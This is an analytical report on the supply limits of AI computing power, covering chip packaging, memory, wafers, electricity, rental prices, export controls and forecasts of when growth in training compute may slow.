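Even a manufacturer with free capacity needs months to fill an order. According to Epoch AI, the logic die, the silicon that does the calculating, is made about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. TSMC joins the die to its memory about 8 weeks before shipment. A cloud company then takes from a few weeks to three months to install the chip. Even without a queue, an order takes roughly four to seven months to become working capacity.

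### Packaging

Advanced packaging is the manufacturing step that joins logic and memory. TSMC's version, CoWoS, places the logic die next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between the die and the memory.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. These four companies could in principle have obtained up to eight times as many logic dies by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs. They could have gained at most about a tenth more packaging or memory that way, because other buyers used so little of either.

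Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes packaging as the main limit on AI chip output from late 2024 to early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the tighter limit. By July 2026, packaging was holding back production again. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and that he welcomed a competing method, EMIB-T.

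The capacities below are Epoch AI's year-end ranges up to 2025. The later figures are industry estimates from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

| Year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6-fold |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9-fold |
| 2026 | over 106,000 | 1.5-fold |
| 2027 (target) | 227,000 | 2.1-fold |

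TSMC can thus roughly double its packaging capacity in a year or so, which is fast for the chip industry. Much of the delay comes from waiting for tools, which used to arrive in three to six months and can now take as long as eight. Testing also slows production, because each machine can handle fewer chips as tests get longer. A Blackwell chip reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as one from Hopper, the H100's generation, and a Rubin chip could take up to seven times as long. GlobalFoundries, another chipmaker, has agreed to make some of the wiring layers for TSMC, but its production will not ramp up until the first half of 2028.

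### Memory

Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in large quantities. HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips by the end of 2025, partly because each new chip needs more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200.

SK Hynix said in October 2026 that its HBM and ordinary memory were effectively sold out through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*. Its long-term agreements with 14 large customers cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Its claim about the rest relies partly on orders customers are still negotiating, and SK Hynix benefits when buyers expect a shortage. But its competitors describe a similar market. Micron has committed over 75 percent of its output for fiscal 2027, and Samsung expects shortages through 2028, according to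 The Tribune's *Global memory deficit set to prolong Korean chip supercycle through 2028*.

The fastest way to make more HBM is to switch production lines over from ordinary memory. Manufacturers have done this, leaving less ordinary memory for servers, PCs and phones and raising its price. Building new plants takes much longer. *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company has moved up the schedule for its cluster of plants in Yongin by 12 years but does not expect even this to meet demand. Some customers have offered to pay for new production lines and the machines in them. A newcomer with a large budget would have to do something similar, or get its memory through a company that already has a contract.

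### Leading-edge wafers

TSMC (2026) told analysts in April that a new chip plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. It expected supply to stay very tight through 2027. Nvidia uses TSMC's 3-nanometer process for Rubin. A new plant for that process should start volume production in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, followed by one in Arizona in the second half and one in Japan in 2028. Meanwhile, TSMC is converting equipment from its older 5-nanometer process to the 3-nanometer one.

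In 2025 AI companies could still get more wafers by outbidding other industries. Epoch AI expects this to become harder as AI takes a larger share of 3-nanometer production.

A high bid does not guarantee capacity at TSMC. Wei said in July that the company would not suddenly raise its prices four- or fivefold, because its customers could not survive that. TSMC instead decides how much capacity to build by checking customers' forecasts, which add up to more than it believes they will need. It also checks the progress of data centers to make sure its chips won't end up in storage, so a project may need a credible site as well as money. Customers can still buy some wafers beyond their original allocation, but Tom's Hardware reports that they could pay as much as 25 percent more.

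### Buildings and electricity

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, and the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Colossus 1 took little more than four months to open because xAI could use an existing factory. Berg and Ho (2025) write in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that people in the industry would normally consider 16 months very impressive for a similar project.

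Power plants can take longer to build than the data centers they supply. Berg and Ho cite an earlier Epoch AI estimate of about five years for plants larger than 3 gigawatts. A developer that wants power sooner can build near existing plants, divide its chips among several sites, or install its own generators. Connecting a site to the grid can also take time if the utility first has to build new lines and substations.

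How much the need for electrical power limits a project depends on the project's size. A cluster of 29,000 H100s, enough for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP, needs about 40 megawatts, including cooling. If its chips are as efficient as those in Colossus 2, a cluster with a hundred times as much compute needs about 1.8 gigawatts for its computers alone, almost twice the power of Colossus 2.

### What a large buyer does to prices

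Nobody can make more chips within a few weeks, so a project in a hurry has to take capacity from other users. It does this by offering more, and prices rise until the others cut back enough. Let e be the percentage by which other users reduce their use when the price rises by 1 percent. If a new buyer takes a share x of a fixed supply that others had been using in full, then

**New price / old price = (1 − x)^(−1/e)**

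| Share the new buyer takes | Price increase if e = 1 | Price increase if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 20% | 1.25-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold |

The values of e are illustrative. The buyer pays the higher price for every chip it newly rents, not just the last one. If renting half the market raises the price fourfold, a budget 100 times larger buys only 25 times as much compute. The supply available to rent is also much smaller than the world's total, because many chips are already under long contracts.

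In early 2026 demand for AI agents grew faster than cloud companies could install chips, and by May the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30 percent. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. Prices rose faster on the spot market, where customers rent without a long contract. An hour on a Blackwell chip went from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*.

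AI companies also rationed the compute they had. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that Anthropic capped usage at peak hours and scheduled training around them. OpenAI shut down its video app Sora, partly to free chips for coding and business products. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said she spent much of her time looking for compute available soon. The shortage came partly from caution. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that buying too much compute could bankrupt the company if demand fell short, and that nothing could hedge this risk.

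Rental prices kept climbing until the autumn. Since January, they had risen 160 percent for the H200, 120 percent for the B200 and 35 percent for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. When rents rise 120 percent, a dollar rents less than half as much compute as before. Better chips take about three years to make up for that if price-performance improves at its long-term rate of 30 percent a year, and about two years at the recent rate of 49 percent. Customers with long contracts paid more when they renewed. Nvidia said in November that some had paid up to twice their original rate for Hopper chips, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

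Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX then cut its rates for smaller Blackwell clusters from about $15 per chip per hour to between $10 and $12. Contract prices for B300s and GB300s fell 10 percent in November, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis in IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. Musk replied that only blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper, and that large blocks with fast connections were becoming much more expensive. His company rents out such large blocks, so he has an interest in high prices, though he was also trying to rent chips himself. If he is right, chips became cheaper to rent for small projects but not for those that need tens of thousands of connected chips for one training run.

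Smaller customers usually bear more of a price rise, because large companies can secure supplies through long-term agreements. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that the price of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU, rose from about $8,565 in March 2025 to $16,000 in August 2026. The memory shortage has also made it harder for makers of phones, PCs and game consoles to avoid raising their prices, according to Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*.

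### Export controls and local votes

Projects in China cannot get the best chips with money alone, because the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to a chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and partly loosened them later that year. Some older chips still reach China legally. Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion worth of Hopper products there in the quarter that ended in October 2026, about 2 percent of its data-center revenue.

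The United States and its allies also restrict exports of HBM and of the machines that print the finest circuits, so Huawei depends on a separate manufacturing chain. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. If Colossus 2 has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, Horinger has about 105,000, roughly as many as Colossus 1 had when it opened in 2024.

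Some buyers get around the controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI compute in the country. Even the highest estimate is only slightly more than Colossus 2 has today. The controls have also left more HBM for American buyers. China was a major customer for it until new US rules closed that market after December 2024, and the four American chip designers then took nearly all of the supply.

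Local voters in the United States can keep a project from building where it wants, and in November 2026 they voted against data centers in several ballots. A rich developer can move to another town, but it may lose the time it spent on permits and a power connection.

### How much could a national project buy?

A government could override some of these limits. In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated that a US national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. The project would combine private companies' AI hardware and spend as large a share of national income as the Apollo program once did. Berg and Ho assumed ample money and political support and looked mainly at physical limits.

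In one of their two estimates of the compute, Berg and Ho started from Apollo's peak share of US output, 0.8 percent, which would be about $244 billion a year today. They assumed three years of such spending, with 80 percent going to hardware whose price-performance improves 30 percent a year. A 100-day run on this hardware, at 40 percent utilization and with 8-bit numbers, would use 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

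For their second estimate, they projected Nvidia's sales and the US share of AI compute, which gave 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. They said these could perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, but with the same utilization and number format as in the first estimate, the figure is closer to 1.9 × 10^29.

Berg and Ho estimated that these chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power. Companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027, and the government could speed up construction by using the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first. Berg and Ho therefore expected power to be less of a problem than chips.

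The power estimate looks too low. It seems to be based on the assumption that a chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed draws only 40 percent of its full power, but chips use a lot of power even while they wait for data. Without that reduction, the project would need 18.5 gigawatts. As a check, at Colossus 2's ratio of computing capacity to power, 27 million H100-equivalents would need 17 gigawatts before cooling, about twice the planned gas capacity. Power could therefore prevent such a run at a single site, though the project might spread it over many sites.

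Chips have arrived sooner than Berg and Ho expected. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. About 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States, so the American total was roughly 14 million. If that total has since grown 2.6-fold a year, like the world's, it passed the projected 27 million around September 2026, more than a year early. Private companies paid for the chips, and their yearly spending on AI infrastructure now far exceeds the $244 billion Berg and Ho estimated.

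But the chips belong to many owners. The largest site has about an eighteenth of the 27 million chips, and the largest known training run used about a four-hundredth of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. A national project would now have to combine existing chips more than buy new ones. Berg and Ho estimated that combining them would alone give the largest project four to five times as much compute. They also warned that such a large increase requires time-consuming test runs, and that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips.

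### How much can a buyer add, and how soon?

The table gives rough estimates, in orders of magnitude, for a small project and a leading lab, assuming that both can pay.

| Time available | Project with 3,000 H100s | Leading lab | What limits the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few months | Up to 2 | 0.1 | Finished clusters for rent |
| One year | About 2 | 0.6 | Packaging and memory |
| Three years | Up to 3 | 1.2 to 1.8 | Memory and wafer plants, and power |

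To get 100 times as much compute, the small project would need to lease a cluster the size of Colossus 1, if an owner is willing. Getting much more than that within a year is difficult because suppliers of larger amounts usually want 12 to 18 months' notice. Getting 1,000 times as much would take 3 million H100-equivalents, which would need about 1.9 gigawatts of power and cost around $70 billion to build.

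The same lease of Colossus 1 increased Anthropic's capacity by less than a quarter, or 0.1 orders of magnitude. A leading lab can roughly quadruple its capacity in a year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025. In that time, TSMC can install more packaging tools and memory makers can convert some of their lines, but a new chip plant takes longer than that to build.

The total computing power of the chips sold worldwide each year grows only about 2.5-fold a year, so a lab can grow its compute fourfold a year only by buying a larger share of those chips each year. Over three years, fourfold annual growth would add 1.8 orders of magnitude of compute, while a constant share would add about 1.2. A new chip plant takes three to five years to reach full output, so a lab's compute in late 2029 will depend mostly on plants that manufacturers have already begun to build.

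## What happens when spending can no longer grow faster than the chip industry?

A lab can increase its compute faster than the world total grows by acquiring chips that others would have used. The leading labs as a group can do this only until they use nearly all of the world's AI chips. After that, their combined compute grows no faster than the chip industry's output, however much money they have.

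### How fast the world's supply grows

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the data are too noisy to tell a lasting slowdown from a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second.

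Growth in total capacity changes more slowly than growth in sales. Total capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in total capacity will settle at that rate too.

### How much room the leading labs have left

By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were running if chips take three months to install, and 12 million if they take six. OpenAI and Anthropic used about 2.9 million, or 18 percent of the 16 million. Together with Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, they used about 6.1 million, or 38 percent. The rest had other uses, such as choosing posts and advertisements on social media, supplying smaller AI developers, and running models for biology or robotics.

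The labs' share of world compute changes by the ratio of the two growth rates:

**Share after t years = present share × (labs' growth factor / world growth factor)^t**

In Epoch AI's illustration, two labs start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the total triples, so their share grows by a third each year. The table also shows the case in which the total grows only 2.5-fold a year.

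| World compute grows each year | Labs reach 40% | Labs reach 80% | Labs reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.4 years | 4.8 years | 5.6 years |
| 2.5-fold | 1.5 years | 2.9 years | 3.4 years |

Counting from the end of 2025, the two labs would reach 80 percent in late 2030 at the faster world rate and in late 2028 at the slower one.

The labs' growth would probably slow before that. In the threefold case, everyone else's compute grows by only 28 percent in the fifth year and then has to shrink. Google and Meta would have to give up chips that run their advertising, and many cloud customers hold long contracts. The labs' demand could also make total compute grow faster if manufacturers respond by building more plants.

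### What sets the pace afterward

The growth of world compute has a physical side, the number of chips and the speed of each, and a financial side:

**Growth in compute sold = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar**

Both have to give the same answer. If spending grows faster than factories can expand, prices rise and each dollar buys less.

Most of the money comes from Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which have very large fleets of data centers and are often called hyperscalers. Their capital expenditure, which covers lasting assets such as chips and buildings, has grown about 70 percent a year. Multiplying this 1.7-fold growth by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in price-performance gives 2.5, the same as the measured growth in chip sales. The match is partly luck, since the figures cover different years and not all of this money buys AI chips, but it suggests that higher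 spending accounts for somewhat more than half of the world's compute growth.

If the labs can no longer increase their share, total spending has to grow about 2.7-fold a year for their compute to quadruple every year. Epoch AI expects AI capital expenditure to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, equal to almost 1 percent of world output or about 3 percent of US GDP. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would have to reach $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, which is more than half of today's US GDP.

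Even 70 percent annual growth in capital expenditure is straining the hyperscalers. From 2023 to early 2026, their operating cash flow, the money their businesses bring in before investment, grew only 23 percent a year. Epoch AI calculated that if these trends continued, their combined capital expenditure would exceed their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital expenditure, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year. It also reported that Alphabet's and Meta's free cash flow had turned negative by October, earlier than their trends implied.

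A company can spend more than it takes in as long as investors supply the difference. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reports that the five companies had raised $255 billion from new shares and bonds by early June, more than twice as much as in all of 2025. FactSet (2026) notes that they are also leasing on a large scale. All five remain profitable, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of a chip over the years it is in use. Spending can therefore keep growing after the crossover, but that growth depends on investors' confidence.

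If that confidence fades, compute will still grow. The table shows total world capacity relative to the last year of fast growth. It assumes that price-performance keeps improving 49 percent a year, that nobody retires old chips, and that chips sold in the past year make up 60 percent of capacity at the start, as they do after a long period of 2.5-fold annual growth.

| Years later | Spending grows 70% a year | Spending grows 23% a year | Spending stays flat |
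|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 16 | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 98 | 27 | 13 |
| Time to grow 100-fold | 5 years | 7 years | 10 years |

With flat spending, capacity nearly doubles in the first year because companies still spend as much on chips as in the peak year. Growth then falls toward the rate at which chips get cheaper. If that rate is only the longer-term trend of 30 percent a year, a hundredfold increase takes 14 years.

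### Why training runs cannot keep getting longer

When chips are scarce, a developer can still make a training run larger by training for longer. But if the run lasts too long, a rival who starts later with better chips and algorithms will overtake it. At recent rates of progress, the longest worthwhile run is about 8.6 months. If the deadline is two years away, a developer who waits 15 months and then trains for 8.6 months gets about 2.2 times as much effective compute as one who spends the same money on a run that starts immediately.

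In *The longest training run* (2022), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated how the limit depends on what improves during the wait. They added the last row in 2026.

| What improves while the developer waits | Longest useful run |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budget | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budget | 6.5 months |
| The same, but new chips can join during the run | 10.2 months |

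Developers who can add chips during a run can usefully train for longer, because they no longer have to wait for a bigger budget. The training method is harder to change mid-run. By the table's estimates, the longest worthwhile run would rise from 6.5 months to 1.2 years if budgets stopped growing. This would roughly double the compute in a run, but only once.

Developers don't time their training runs to get the best hardware. *Empirical Evidence Against the Longest Training Run* examined 95 runs and found that their chips were on average two and a half years old. Some developers told the author that jumps in hardware are too hard to predict. Yet the longest run lasted six months, within all but the strictest of the limits. In a reply, an Epoch AI researcher agreed that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the drawbacks of releasing late, but still expected a limit of about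 a year to hold. Under either account, a model that takes two years to train would probably be obsolete on release.

Labs can also give their final training runs a larger share of their chips. In 2024 OpenAI used about a tenth of its research compute for these runs. If a lab's research compute grows 2.5-fold a year and its largest run grows fivefold, that share has to double every year, going from 10 to 100 percent in 3.3 years. Long before then, the lab would have too few chips left for experiments.

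### How earlier forecasts of exhaustion fared

The best-known warning that compute growth would soon end came from *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The paper extended OpenAI's 2018 trend, in which the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, and priced that compute at Google's rental rates for its chips.

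| Comparison | Cost | When one training run would cost as much |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| Apollo program, one year at today's scale | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | | June 2026 |

Cheaper chips hardly changed the result. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost of a run would pass US GDP in May 2027, only 11 months later than if prices stayed constant. Errors in the comparisons also make little difference. Lohn and Musser put Apollo at 2.2 percent of GDP, nearly three times the share Berg and Ho used, but using the lower figure moves the date when a run would reach Apollo's share by only five months.

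They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it hadn't already. It had, since GPT-3 used far less compute than the trend predicted. By mid-2025 the trend would have required a training run of more than 5 billion petaflop/s-days, and Grok 4 used about a thousandth of that.

They were less accurate about what would follow. They expected progress to depend far more on better algorithms and specialized applications than on "massive increases in compute usage", and advised governments to invest in researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on computing. But Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 1,600 times the compute of GPT-3, an increase that took only five years. Compute could still grow roughly fivefold a year after the tenfold yearly trend ended.

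Two of Lohn and Musser's three obstacles also proved easier to overcome than they thought. They considered traffic between processors arguably the main obstacle to larger models, when one of the largest language models had trained on 4,480 GPUs. Colossus 1 opened less than three years later with 100,000. As for supply, they assumed that data centers received 35 million AI chips a year, 28 million of them from Nvidia, and acknowledged that this was probably too high. According to Epoch AI's sales data, Nvidia sold only about 770,000 of its leading AI chips in 2022, equivalent to 270,000 H100s. Supply was much tighter than Lohn and Musser believed, but over the next three years manufacturers sold more than 70 times as much computing power as those chips provided.

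Their third obstacle, cost, still applies to the slower trend. If the largest run of 2026 costs $1 billion and costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year, a single run will cost as much as today's US GDP in a little over eight years.

An article in the magazine Asterisk, written soon after GPT-4's release, based its pessimistic case on memory. Over twenty years, chips had become 90,000 times faster at arithmetic but only 30 times faster at reading memory. If this were the limit, the compute in the largest runs could grow no more than threefold by 2030, and something like GPT-5 might arrive in 2040. If the memory problem eased, the article allowed for growth of 100 to 1,000 times by 2030. Within two years, Grok-3 had used about 22 times as much compute as GPT-4. The pessimistic calculation treated memory speed as a limit on the whole run, but every additional chip comes with its own memory, so a cluster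 with ten times as many chips can read ten times as much data per second.

### Forecasts of a slowdown around 2030

Newer forecasts start from the slower trend and rely more on investors' behavior. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that nobody will pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because the returns are too uncertain. Investors will pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see what the products earn, then decide whether to fund the next. Each round also takes longer than the last. A lab can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, but $3 billion worth may require a new data center, which takes one or two years to build, and $300 billion worth would require new chip plants, which take four or five.

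Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning a project and releasing its product. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. Extrapolating that growth gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it until around 2035.

The slowdown has not yet appeared in the spending figures. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, and Anthropic's has grown even faster. Investors have also waited less than assumed in the argument, since Anthropic's lenders arranged much of their financing before its revenue surged. But demand on this scale has not yet tested the lead times for chip plants, which are the longest.

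Vladimir Nesov's forecast in *Slowdown After 2028* is more severe. Without a transformative commercial success, Nesov expects funding to stop sustaining the current pace around 2029, about when natural text for training also runs out. Repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would then take until about 2050. Compute increases 2,000-fold in six years when it grows 3.55-fold a year, but the same increase takes almost 23 years at 1.4-fold a year, the rate from cheaper chips alone.

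The date is sensitive to small changes in growth rates. If price-performance improves 49 percent a year instead of 40, the second 2,000-fold increase takes 19 years. If price-performance improves 40 percent a year and spending still grows 10 percent a year, the increase takes 17.6 years. It could also take longer, because chip companies pay for research out of their sales. If sales stop growing, their research budgets may stop growing too, and chips could then improve more slowly than they do now.

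### Can revenue keep up?

The commercial success that Nesov's forecast leaves out may already be under way. According to You and Bye, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. It had tripled in 2024 and grown more than fourfold in 2025.

Suppose the two companies' revenue keeps tripling every year while the hyperscalers' capital expenditure grows 70 percent a year from the $730 billion that analysts expected for 2026. Revenue would overtake capital expenditure around the start of 2030, when both would be about $4.4 trillion a year, roughly 4 percent of today's world output. Customers could in principle pay for the expansion, but only if the two companies became larger than any company in history.

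You and Bye point out that if the labs' revenue tripled every year, it would equal today's world economy in about six years, which they do not consider a reasonable forecast. Either growth will slow before then or AI will have reshaped the economy. The 2026 surge may have come from a single advance, coding agents, and could fade as most of the likely customers adopt them. Revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter but took about four months to double again.

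Lenders are preparing for several more years of growth. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone describe the financing of Anthropic's TPUs as the first deal in a program to support more than 20 gigawatts for AI labs through 2028. At $38 billion per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost about $760 billion. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the labs' compute. That conclusion doesn't rule out a slowdown at the end of the decade.

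AI could raise the limits by making the economy grow faster, or by speeding up construction and chip design. Epoch AI calls such effects on lead times very speculative. Better chip design would help even with flat spending. But if AI tools doubled compute per dollar every year, a constant budget would only buy twice as much compute each year, short of today's 2.5-fold growth. Better designs also have to be made in the same chip plants, so AI could improve designs years before it increased the number of chips.

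### Can software take over?

Better algorithms let a lab do more with the chips it has. Estimates of the yearly gain for language models cluster around threefold, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about fourfold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In the past, algorithms contributed less than hardware and spending. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 25-fold, according to Lohn and Musser, while the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms provided about a fifth of the combined gain. Ho and Besiroglu, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, also found that algorithms had mattered less than larger runs over the previous decade.

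It is uncertain whether software can keep improving at this rate without more compute, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. Epoch AI argues that slower compute growth would mean fewer or smaller experiments, making new methods harder to find. Labs act as if this were true, using most of their research compute for work other than final training runs. OpenAI's researchers also use coding agents heavily, and Epoch AI estimates that the value of that use has recently doubled about every month. This shows that research is using more compute, but not how much slower research would be without the increase.

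Z.ai spent less than a twentieth as much on research compute as OpenAI did in a comparable period, yet its GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability in October 2026, six to seven months behind the leading closed models. This does not show that the leaders could have advanced as fast with so few chips, because a follower can study the leaders' published methods and train on their models' answers. The period from 1960 to 1990, as Moravec describes it, is the closest thing to a test of AI research on flat computing power. Progress was slow, though researchers also lacked data and ideas.

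A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose research compute has grown fourfold a year, like OpenAI's total capacity, and that this growth was responsible for all of the threefold yearly gain from algorithms. Since 3 is 4 to the power of 0.79,

**Yearly gain from algorithms = (yearly growth in research compute)^0.79**

The table compares long-run rates in this extreme with those in the opposite one, in which algorithms improve threefold a year whatever happens to compute. The rates are based on the assumption that training and research compute grow at the same rate once the labs' share of world compute stops rising.

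| Case | Compute growth per year | Gain from algorithms | Combined gain | Time to a 100-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs since 2020 | 5 | 3 | 15 | 1.7 years |
| Chip industry's rate, algorithms unaffected | 2.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 2.3 years |
| Chip industry's rate, algorithms fully dependent | 2.5 | 2.1 | 5.2 | 2.8 years |
| Flat spending, algorithms unaffected | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 3.1 years |
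| Flat spending, algorithms fully dependent | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 6.4 years |

If the labs' spending grows only as fast as the chip industry, progress slows moderately, whether or not software progress depends on compute. If spending stops growing, the wait is three years without that dependence and more than six with it. AI agents that do research could improve all of these figures by getting more new ideas out of each experiment, but they run on the same chips that the experiments need.
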